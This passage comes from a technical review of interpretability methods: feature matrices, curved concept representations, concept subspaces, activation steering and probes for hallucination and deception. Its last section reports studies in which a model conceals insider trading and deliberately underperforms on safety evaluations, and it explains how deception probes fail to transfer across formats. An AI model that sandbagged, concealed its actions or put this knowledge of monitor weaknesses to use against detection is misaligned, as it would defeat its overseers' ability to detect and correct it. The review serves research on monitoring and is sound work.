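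An interpretability method that ranks eigenvectors and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues would miss this explanation. A method that looks for the same directions in every trained model would also miss it, since different circulant matrices solve the task equally well. The relation between the entries has to stay the same, but it can be hard to spot. For multiplication, the matrix shows no obvious pattern until one reorders its rows and columns by powers of 2 modulo 61, a step that comes from group theory. In a language model, researchers would not know in advance which reordering to try.

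The same problem limits the use of these matrices as an early warning. Their distance from circulant form shrank steadily during rounds when test accuracy did not change, so it showed progress that did not appear in the usual measures. But Mallinar and colleagues could compute this distance only because they knew the form of the final solution. Their more general measure, similarity to the final AGOP, requires a fully trained model.

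Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, offer another account of models trained on such discrete data. They prove that, under certain norm constraints, the best classifier varies at each training input x only along x. If it varied by the same amount at every input, its AGOP would be proportional to the average of xxᵀ, which does not depend on the labels. The AGOP could then have as many dimensions as the data, even though the classifier varies along only one dimension at each input. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, they observed a weaker form of this alignment, which correlated with success on the test set.

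### A condition that holds at the end of training

By 2025 the ansatz had considerable empirical support but no general derivation, and it had a free parameter, s, that had to change with depth in linear networks. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an alternative, which they call FACT, from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero when training has converged. Let λ be the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. Convergence means that

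$$\lambda W + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i h_i^\top = 0.$$

Multiplying by Wᵀ on the left turns Wᵀgᵢ into the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which gives

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\nabla_h \ell_i\right) h_i^\top.$$

This equality has no free exponent. It combines the gradient of the loss with the input, whereas the AGOP combines the gradient of the output with itself. In ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the two sides of the equality generally matched more closely at convergence than the two sides of the ansatz.

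FACT is exact because it assumes little about what the network has learned. It requires weight decay and holds at any point where the gradient is zero, even at a poor solution. The match was weak for most of training, so the theorem describes where training can end but not how the network gets there.

Belkin co-authored both the ansatz and this paper, much of which defends the ansatz as a good approximation. For kernels that depend on inner products, the paper shows that the AGOP and a version of the FACT matrix are sums of the same terms over pairs of examples and differ only in how the pairs are weighted. Both kinds of weight measure how similar the two examples are. On modular arithmetic, the two sets of weights were nearly proportional (R² = 0.987). On tabular data, an RFM that used FACT had an average accuracy of 85.2 per cent, against 85.1 with the AGOP.

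The two can still disagree almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case with the target

$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

All but one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest take random values. On the common input, the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate the AGOP. But fitting the rare inputs requires a much larger coefficient on x₃x₄, which the network needs larger weights to produce. After training, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the FACT matrix and less than 0.068 with the AGOP.

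The authors present this as an artificial worst case, but it also illustrates behaviour that appears only on rare inputs. x₃ and x₄ are barely visible in an AGOP averaged over ordinary data but clearly visible in the weights. This suggests comparing the two matrices and investigating any direction that has large weights but rarely affects the output. Such a direction may not reflect a hidden behaviour, since leftover initial weights and fitted noise can look the same. The comparison also requires enough rare inputs in training for the network to learn from them. This experiment met that condition because training used exact averages over the whole distribution instead of a finite sample.

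## The shape of concepts inside language models

Small networks that learn modular arithmetic represent numbers as angles on a circle. Large language models also arrange weekdays and months in circles, so at least some concepts do not fit on a single line in activation space. Researchers have since measured the shapes of concepts and how many dimensions they fill, but the results depend heavily on the method.

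### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Any two one-dimensional features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so they first needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as indicators for different dog breeds. A circle is irreducible because a point's first coordinate gives information about its second however the axes are turned, and no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points.

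A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many dictionary entries that point in similar directions, because its penalty discourages using two entries at once. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped entries by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and measured how reducible the resulting points were. In GPT-2 small they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and months. Compared with typical groups, the weekday group's two coordinates remained more dependent on each other under every rotation, and fewer of its points fit into a narrow band around a line.

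Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circular representations or merely form them as a by-product. They identified tasks that require modular arithmetic with days and months, and altered the circular representations inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models performed these tasks. They conclude that the models use the circles to compute.

Engels and colleagues point out that these features are still linear in one sense, because a plane contains the whole circle. Any function of the weekday depends on the activations only through two measurements, cos θ and sin θ, so a multi-index model with r = 2 can describe it. One measurement is not enough, because on an evenly spaced circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the direction through Monday.

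Engels and colleagues reported that mentioning an early hour moves a day's representation towards the previous day and a late hour moves it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days mean anything in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the weekday's activation along the curve in equal steps.

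In Llama, moving the activation at layer 2 changed the output very little near each day and rapidly between days. The derivatives from layer 2 to layer 28 showed the same pattern, with a region of low sensitivity around each of the seven days. These regions extended inwards and outwards from the curve like spokes. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced a smoother response, which may be why earlier work with late-layer steering reported continuous change.

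The steps might exist only because the vocabulary has seven weekday names. Gupta and colleagues' sentences reduce this problem, because weekday names receive only 2 per cent of the next-token probability, compared with 74 per cent in the earlier work's arithmetic questions. Removing weekday names from the output weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

They also combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8 per cent) lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour, but steps of the same length in the off-circle direction that separates early from late hours changed it by one to two hours. In 32,799 excerpts of web text,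 weekday activations clustered around the seven spokes, with few between them.

The plane is therefore a good place to look for the model's representation of weekdays, but a smooth curve through it includes states that may never occur in the model. An analyst who steers the model to a point halfway between two values of a concept can't assume that the point functions as an intermediate value.

### Directions, subspaces and curves compared

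Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods for locating a concept in four instruction-tuned models. The six concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method represents a concept as a shape in activation space. The researchers drew a point s from the shape and replaced the activation h with (1 − α)h + αs while the model answered an unrelated prompt. Another language model then scored the answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of four scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, the variety of its instances, fluency, and how well the answer follows the prompt.

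On Gemma-3-1B, the five methods that use affine subspaces scored between 1.54 and 1.59. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin, in this case by the concept's mean activation. The two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68, and a selection of sparse autoencoder entries scored 0.99.

The single directions had no offset, so this comparison changes both the offset and the number of dimensions, and it can't show on its own that concepts need several dimensions. Removing the offset from the affine methods lowered their scores, while increasing their dimension from 1 to 16 generally had little effect. Appapogu and colleagues also tried a control that scattered points evenly in all directions around the concept's mean. It scored 1.39 and matched the best affine method on variety. In this model, the concept's location seems to matter more than its shape. The control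 did much worse in the other three models, so the directions must contribute more there.

Only days and years have an order that allows a curve to be fitted. The main comparison uses days, and the table gives the overall scores for days.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference in means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
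| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve clearly beats the affine subspaces only in Gemma-3-27B, and in that comparison the curve had data for all seven days while the affine methods had some days withheld. When both have days withheld, they tie in Gemma and the affine subspaces do better in the other two models. The curve's good scores also don't show that the space between days has meaning. If the output changes in steps, as Gupta and colleagues found, a point between Monday and Tuesday can still produce a fluent sentence about one of those days.

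The benchmark measures how well a shape elicits a concept when it overwrites part of the activation. This is a reasonable test of a steering method, but a shape could score well without being the one the model uses on ordinary text.

### Estimators that disagree

Different methods can identify different subspaces for the same concept in the same model. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five methods for estimating the subspace on BERT, an older text model, and HuBERT, a speech model. They trained one classifier on the part of the activation inside the estimated subspace and another on the part outside it. They call the first classifier's accuracy retention and the second's leakage. A complete subspace has high retention, and its leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.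 They used separate data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and test them.

The table gives retention, then leakage, as percentages for the gender and profession of people described in short biographies and for speech sounds (phones) in recordings.

| Estimator | Gender | Profession | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a standard probe) | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 |
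| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 |
| Principal components of class means | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 |
| LEACE (a concept-erasure method) | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 |
| Ideal values | 99.1 / 53.5 | 74.7 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 7.8 |

The ideal values are the accuracy on the full activation and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Classifiers on a small subspace sometimes generalise slightly better than those on the full activation. The fifth estimator, which uses the covariance between activations and labels, gave nearly the same results as the class means.

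For gender, the subspaces found by the probe and LEACE have equally high retention, so measuring retention alone would miss the 40-percentage-point difference in their leakage. After the probe's subspace is deleted, a new classifier still identifies gender 98.7 per cent of the time.

The earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 shows how this happens. For the property that x₁ is positive, the best probe was (1, 0), while the difference between the class means pointed along (1, 0.9). Deleting the probe's direction leaves x₂, from which a classifier can still recover the property with 86 per cent accuracy. Deleting the class-mean direction leaves only multiples of x₂ − 0.9x₁, which is independent of x₁, so accuracy falls to chance. However, the class-mean direction is slightly worse for detecting the property, with 93 per cent accuracy compared with the probe's 100.

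For a property with two classes, LEACE measures the activation with the probe and subtracts a multiple of the class-mean difference. In the example, this turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂ − 0.9x₁). Because LEACE uses both vectors, its retention in the table is close to that of linear discriminant analysis and its leakage is close to that of the class means. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector used to read a feature from the vector that carries it, and LEACE puts that distinction into practice.

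LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can beat guessing on the data used for the estimate, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Leakage for phones was 29.6 per cent on unseen recordings, almost four times the ideal. Erasure can also damage other concepts. Deleting LEACE's profession subspace raised the error in predicting gender from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent, while deleting the probe's profession subspace had no such effect. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability would have to check for both leakage and damage to other concepts, using data that wasn't used to find the subspace.

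### Counting dimensions

The estimators above use at most about one dimension per class, so the number of labels limits how many dimensions they can find, regardless of how the model represents the concept. They assign gender one dimension because the dataset has two genders. Naowarat and colleagues' experiments on speaker identity show what can happen when a concept has an open-ended set of values.

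HuBERT's activations have 768 dimensions. A 40-dimensional speaker subspace captured speaker identity almost perfectly when it was estimated from the same 40 speakers used for testing. When the subspace was estimated from 1,172 other speakers, 40 dimensions gave 61 per cent retention and 40 per cent leakage, against ideals of 80 and 3 per cent. Using 500 dimensions improved these to 77 and 7 per cent, but a classifier could then identify phones from the speaker subspace about 70 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent. The larger subspace therefore captured new speakers' identities more completely but was less exclusive to speaker information. Harmful requests are also an open-ended set, so a subspace estimated from known examples might generalise just as poorly.

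Language identity also has an open-ended set of values. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) tracked activations through the last layers of a Japanese-adapted Llama model on 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms. The large changes occurred in a few coordinates, which suggests language identity occupies few dimensions. But one direction is enough to separate two languages, so this result does not show how many dimensions many languages need.

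*There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that even thousands of languages can be represented with few extra dimensions. The proof starts with a space of meanings shared by all languages and attaches to each meaning vector a short vector that identifies the language. The language vectors need only be separated by some minimum angle, and the number of vectors that can meet this condition grows exponentially with the dimension. The number of extra dimensions therefore needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, and 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. The theorem doesn't show that training finds this arrangement. Bafna and colleagues also trained small four-layer BERT encoders on up to 100 languages with a fixed number of dimensions. In four of eight set-ups, adding languages made translations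 align less well and distorted the relations between meanings within each language. In the other four, at least one of these measures held steady or improved. Since the theorem shows that the dimensions need not run out, they attribute the deterioration to the data and the training conditions.

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found that the subspace for a single language had a median of 335 out of 768 dimensions. That subspace holds most of the variation among texts in the language, including their content, so 335 is not the number of dimensions that encode which language a text is in.

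The strongest recent claim that a concept lies along a single line concerns concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something physical. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B. At every layer, they subtracted the mean activation for abstract nouns from the mean for concrete ones, then stacked the resulting vectors and extracted the leading directions. They tested these directions on 500 pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a broken window and a window of opportunity. From the middle layers on, the first direction alone separated the two uses with an AUROC of about 0.90, where AUROC is the probability that a random literal example scores above a random figurative one. Using two, three or four directions gave a lower AUROC.

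Ghosh and Jiang take this drop as evidence that concreteness occupies one dimension, but their scoring rule could produce it anyway. They average the readings along all the directions with equal weight. If the first reading has an AUROC of 0.90 and the added ones are equally variable noise, the average has an AUROC of about 0.82 with two directions and 0.74 with four. A classifier that could choose the weights would ignore the noise. Each layer also contributes only one vector, so the second, third and fourth directions describe how that vector changes from layer to layer and cannot reveal a second dimension of concreteness within a layer.

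Other results in the same paper support the first direction better. Without further training, it distinguished idioms and metaphors from literal uses in Llama with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for classifiers trained on the full activation. The gap was larger (0.86 against 0.96) on one dataset of metonymy, in which a place name might stand for an institution. With steering along the direction, 71 of 100 rewrites of figurative sentences were literal, compared with 42 without steering. Steering the opposite way made only 12 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering. The direction affects the output, but the model may well represent concreteness in other directions too.

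Representing word meaning as a whole takes more dimensions. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) combined the weights of 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meanings of words. They tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land closest to Beijing. Accuracy rose from 47 to 80 per cent when they applied the combined weights to the activations before doing the arithmetic. Using the weights of all heads worked less well for most tasks. They could reduce the 80-head transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy.

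### Dictionaries of curved shapes

Counting dimensions one concept at a time depends on knowing which concepts to look for. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, learn a dictionary without labels. Each entry, or latent, is a quadratic function of the activation x:

$$x^\top W x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2,$$

where the λⱼ and vⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of dimensions the latent uses. A circle needs two, since the sum of two squared readings is constant along it. Each latent is thus a small multi-index model of the activations.

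They trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. In the composite version, each latent can combine only a few squared readings from a shared list. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of these latents well. In the unrestricted quadratic version, nearly all latents were high-rank, and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations better than the composite version did.

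The figure of five dimensions therefore partly results from the restriction. The high ranks do not measure concepts any better, because replacing the latents with rotated mixtures of themselves leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Ten two-dimensional latents can become ten latents of up to 20 dimensions each this way, and only the sparsity penalty discourages it. The composite version outperforms one in which every latent is a single squared reading, which is better evidence that some structure extends beyond single directions.

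When Dooms and colleagues changed only the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent. But the space of quadratic functions spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90 per cent for similar penalties. Ordinary sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 showed a milder form of this pattern, with unstable latents inside a stable region. Dooms and colleagues have not yet altered the latents inside the model to test whether its behaviour depends on them.

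### The tangent plane

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate the straight and curved parts of an activation without a dictionary. They treat the activations that occur in practice as a surface inside the much larger activation space. The tangent plane at a point contains the directions in which one can move a very small distance without leaving the surface.

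Suppose an activation combines a linear concept of strength a along c with a position θ on a circle of radius ρ:

$$h = a\,c + \rho\,(\cos\theta\; e_1 + \sin\theta\; e_2),$$

where c, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Changing a moves h along c. Changing θ moves it along −sin θ e₁ + cos θ e₂, which is perpendicular to the circular part of h. Projecting h onto the tangent plane therefore keeps the linear part ac and removes the circular part. The remainder, which is perpendicular to the plane, is the circular part alone.

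Mackey and colleagues tested the idea on a small network with 16-dimensional activations, which they trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition. When they kept only the tangent part, the reconstruction remained almost perfectly intact, but addition fell to chance. Keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition and badly damaged the reconstruction.

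For language models, they estimated tangent planes by finding the directions in which nearby token embeddings vary and using derivatives to carry those directions forward through the layers. They then read words from the tangent and perpendicular parts of each activation with the J-lens, an existing tool that approximates the remaining layers by their average derivative. On Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six test sets and equal ones on the sixth, which concerned poetry. The tangent part also gave better readings on OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B for test sets about multilingual text, typos and associations. The exception was arithmetic, where the perpendicular part gave better readings than the whole activation on OLMo, and either part alone gave worse readings on LLaMA.

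This suggests that much of what the J-lens can read is linear and that arithmetic relies more on curved structure. But Mackey and colleagues call the split a heuristic, and it is exact only for special shapes. Part of an ellipse, for example, remains in the tangent plane. A constant offset contributes no tangent direction, so it generally counts as curved. Since offsets mattered so much in the comparison by Appapogu and colleagues, counting them as curved could affect the results in real models.

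Tangent planes also differ from point to point, so directions can cancel when a method averages them over inputs. The tangent directions around a full circle, for example, average to zero. When Mackey and colleagues restricted the J-lens to tangent directions before averaging over inputs, its readings became much worse, which they traced to cancellation in the middle and late layers. Averaging outer products, as the AGOP does, avoids this problem for a circle, because the outer products of the circle's tangent directions average to half the identity on the plane of e₁ and e₂. The AGOP therefore recovers the plane.

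Outer products do not help if the relevant subspace changes with context. Suppose the surrounding text puts the model in one of 1,000 equally common contexts, and in each context a property lies along a different one of 1,000 perpendicular directions. The property's AGOP, averaged over all contexts, has the same eigenvalue, 0.001, in every direction, although only one direction matters in each context. A multi-index model could still include all the directions from two or three contexts in a small central subspace, but with 1,000 contexts the central subspace is the whole space.

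The cancellation that Mackey and colleagues observed does not show which case applies to language models, because a fixed circle would produce it too. Gupta and colleagues tested weekdays more directly by swapping all seven days into each of many excerpts. Changing the excerpt moved the seven activations together but did not rotate their arrangement, so one plane works for weekdays in all the contexts they tried, provided the analyst corrects for the shift. For other concepts, an analyst can estimate the subspace in one set of contexts and measure its leakage in another.

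## Detecting and steering safety-relevant behaviour

Weekdays and countries are convenient test cases because people agree on the labels. Deception and hallucination are harder to label, and a monitor for them has to work in settings unlike those in its training examples.

### Recursive Feature Machines on activations

The group that developed Recursive Feature Machines has applied them to this problem. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use the following method:

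1. Collect prompts and label each 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if not. As few as 64 prompts can be enough.
2. Run the language model and record the last token's activation at every layer.
3. For each layer, fit an RFM that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Take the top eigenvectors of the RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept vectors.
5. Project the activations onto the concept vectors, join the readings from all layers into one list, and fit a final predictor to it.

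*Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

The AGOP in step 4 is computed from the RFM, so it measures which directions affect the RFM's prediction of the label, not which directions affect the language model's output. In this respect, the concept vectors are like those of any other probe.

The table compares RFMs with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using figures from the February 2025 version. HaluEval contains correct and hallucinated answers, and FAVA contains passages with and without hallucinations. The F1 score combines the share of hallucinations a detector catches with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. In the all-layers columns, the probe and the final predictor are the same type of model.

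| Probe | HaluEval accuracy, best layer | HaluEval accuracy, all layers | FAVA F1, best layer | FAVA F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 91.6% | 93.8% | 0.614 | 0.652 |
| Linear regression | 92.0% | 92.9% | 0.603 | 0.620 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 93.5% | 0.235 | 0.355 |

On HaluEval, combining layers adds between 0.7 and 2.2 points. The RFM scores lowest of the three with a single layer and highest with all layers combined, where it leads logistic regression by 0.3 points.

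An RFM's main advantage, in principle, is that it can find several directions per layer. The RFM rows use two for HaluEval and three for FAVA. Beaglehole and colleagues also tested one RFM direction per layer with linear regression as the final predictor. This version reached 93.7 per cent on HaluEval and the same 0.652 on FAVA, so the extra directions seem to add almost nothing, although this comparison also changes the final predictor. The same set-up reached 92.9 per cent on HaluEval when the directions came from linear regression. The RFM's small gain therefore seems to come from finding a slightly better single direction in each layer.

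The wide F1 gap on FAVA is partly due to thresholds. Logistic regression classified 61.4 per cent of passages correctly, against 68.4 per cent for the RFM. Logistic regression's accuracy and F1 score together imply that it flagged only about one passage in seven, although nearly half contained a hallucination. A lower threshold would probably have raised its F1 score without changing the directions. Each test also used only 100 passages, and accuracy varied by about four points between random splits.

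No combination of direction-finding method and final predictor consistently performs best on benchmarks of harmful requests, toxic messages and untruthful answers. For toxic messages with Llama-3.1-8B, the best detector found its directions with linear regression and used an RFM as the final predictor. For harmful requests, the detector had an F1 score of 0.82 with one RFM direction per layer and 0.69 with two.

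The probes did far better on HaluEval than GPT-4o, which classified 65.2 per cent of the answers correctly. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same benchmark, while GPT-4o was given none. ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's hallucinated answers, so a probe may also have learned to recognise their style.

### Steering with the same directions

To steer a model, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of each layer's top eigenvector to the activation of every token. One fixed vector per layer was enough to make a model answer in Mandarin or translate Python into JavaScript. They find it surprising that the same direction works for detection and steering, since telling English from Chinese is trivial and nothing guarantees that adding the direction that separates them will make a model translate a sentence. RFM vectors did best for programming languages, where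 vectors from principal component analysis failed completely. For human languages, all the methods worked about equally well.

The *Science* version covers 512 concepts: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert, and people who love a particular place. *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* (MIT News) gives the example of finding "conspiracy theorist" from 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. Finding and steering a concept took under a minute on one graphics processor, according to *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (Patringenaru, 2026).

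The results are very sensitive to details of the method. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, kept the data and the RFM fixed and changed only which token supplied the activations. Every prompt ends with the same four formatting tokens. Steering succeeded for 10 per cent of the fears when one of these tokens supplied the activations, and for 75 per cent when another did. The *Science* paper's choice of token gave a success rate of 49.3 per cent over all 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the words introducing the concept raised this to 78.2 per cent.

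They then replaced the labels 0 and 1 with the amount of attention on those words, because an instruction affects some prompts much more than others. For example, telling a model to act as someone afraid of snakes changes its answer to a question about fears but hardly changes its answer to one about the colour of the sky. The full method steered about 95 per cent of the concepts. Failing to steer a model towards a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

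Does successful steering show that a direction *is* the model's own representation? Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, provide the best evidence that it does not. They let the strength of steering depend on the activation:

$$\tilde h = h + (c\cdot h + c_0)\,d.$$

Here d is a fixed steering direction, and the "sensing vector" c and the constant c₀ determine how much of d to add. The formula uses c to read the activations and d to change them, a distinction similar to the one Garg and colleagues make between probe vectors and representation vectors. Training on ten prompts with desired completions sets c and c₀ at every layer. The table gives accuracy on 11 tasks, averaged over four models.

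| Direction | Fixed strength | Context-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66% | 79% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 76% |
| Difference in means | 67% | 76% |
| Random | 29% | 62% |

RFM directions are no better than simpler ones when the steering strength is fixed, but outperform them by about three points when it depends on context. The gain is largest on complex tasks such as step-by-step arithmetic, with little or none for changes of sentiment or style.

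Steering with a random direction and context-dependent strength works almost as well as steering with an RFM direction and fixed strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensing vectors contain about 131,000 trained numbers, enough for training to make a previously meaningless direction useful. Random directions could also be used to detect concepts. At the best layer, their accuracy averaged between 85 and 96 per cent, depending on the model and the type of random direction, against 98 to 99 per cent for RFM directions. Picking the best of 32 layers on 100 test prompts would raise the accuracy of pure guessing to only about 60 per cent, so the random directions captured some information about the concepts. Perhaps the two classes of prompt differ in a few dominant dimensions that affect readings along nearly every direction. Averaged over all layers, random directions reached only 66 to 68 per cent,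 while RFM directions reached 93 to 97. High accuracy at every layer is therefore more informative about a direction than high accuracy at one chosen layer, which even random directions can achieve.

Steering also has side effects. Hsu and colleagues found that general instruction-following hardly suffered, while narrow tasks could lose much more, so a broad benchmark can miss the damage. *SteeringControl* (2025) tested five popular steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found severe entanglement between behaviours, which depended on the combination of method, model and target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that evaluating on ordinary prompts can overstate how specific steering is. Steering made models more faithful to the information in their prompt and left their fluency and general performance intact, but it also made them more susceptible to irrelevant or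 misleading information.

Steering fewer tokens can reduce the capability a model loses when steered. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* changes a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary. This restored honesty with much less loss of capability than steering every token. Arditi and colleagues described a single direction for refusal in 2024, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent harmfulness along a different direction.

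### Deception probes and transfer

The best-known test of a deception monitor is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained linear probes on simple data, such as statements a model made when told to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1 per cent of unrelated chats, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

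Later results suggest that transfer depends heavily on how the training and test data resemble each other. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B with honest and false answers about 12 facts in one domain (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The best transfer between domains reached an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies in all three domains followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. Training on one format of deception and testing on another would show which it learned.

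Suppose a probe for lies reads two coordinates of the activation. Coordinate t is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and coordinate s is 1 for one template and −1 for the other. In the training data s always equals t, so the smallest weights that fit the labels are equal for both coordinates. In a new format where s is unrelated to t, the two cancel half the time and the probe has to guess, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. If the template coordinate is twice as large, s decides every answer and accuracy falls to 50 per cent. As with the correlated inputs earlier, more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The analyst has to choose which part of activation space the probe may use, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) frames the problem this way.

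*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Selecting the best universal probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Matching a different probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but this is an upper limit because the matching used the test results. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline.

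These gains are evidence against a single deception direction that works everywhere. A multi-index description could still hold, with several relevant directions covering different kinds of deception, but an analyst would need labelled examples of each kind to find them all. A monitor built from examples of only some kinds would fail the completeness test.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels to find directions, but they have done worse than simple supervised methods on known concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering towards them in Gemma 2 models. The difference in means was among the best methods for detection, prompting was best for steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. The detection result is unsurprising, because supervised methods receive examples of exactly the property that the test measures. The comparison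 doesn't measure how well sparse autoencoders find properties that nobody has labelled.

The two approaches can also work together. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder to remove irrelevant features from a supervised concept vector. This could help with templates, provided the autoencoder has separate features for the template and for deception.

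### Reading a property and using it

A probe can read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses a direction, researchers often replace an activation's component along that direction with the component from another input, then check whether the output changes to match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this test, called subspace activation patching, can also mislead.

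Suppose a layer has three units. When some property of the input has the value x, the units take the values h = (x, 0, x), and the rest of the network computes

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

On ordinary inputs, y = x and the value reaches the output through the third unit. The first unit also carries x, but the output does not depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second unit affects the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

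Let h′ be the activation for another value, x′. Patching along a unit vector v replaces h with h + (v·h′ − v·h)v. For v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, this adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units. The output becomes 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, so the patch appears to work perfectly, although v has no component along the third unit. The patch uses information from the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues also report such directions in language models, in tasks such as recalling facts and identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

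The test fails to separate several quite different directions in this example. All four in the table change the output to exactly x′.

| Direction | How an analyst might find it | Does the patched activation occur on ordinary inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | Difference in means, or a regularised linear probe | Yes |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | AGOP of the rest of the network | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | Knowledge of the mechanism | No |
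| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | Search for directions that change the output | No |

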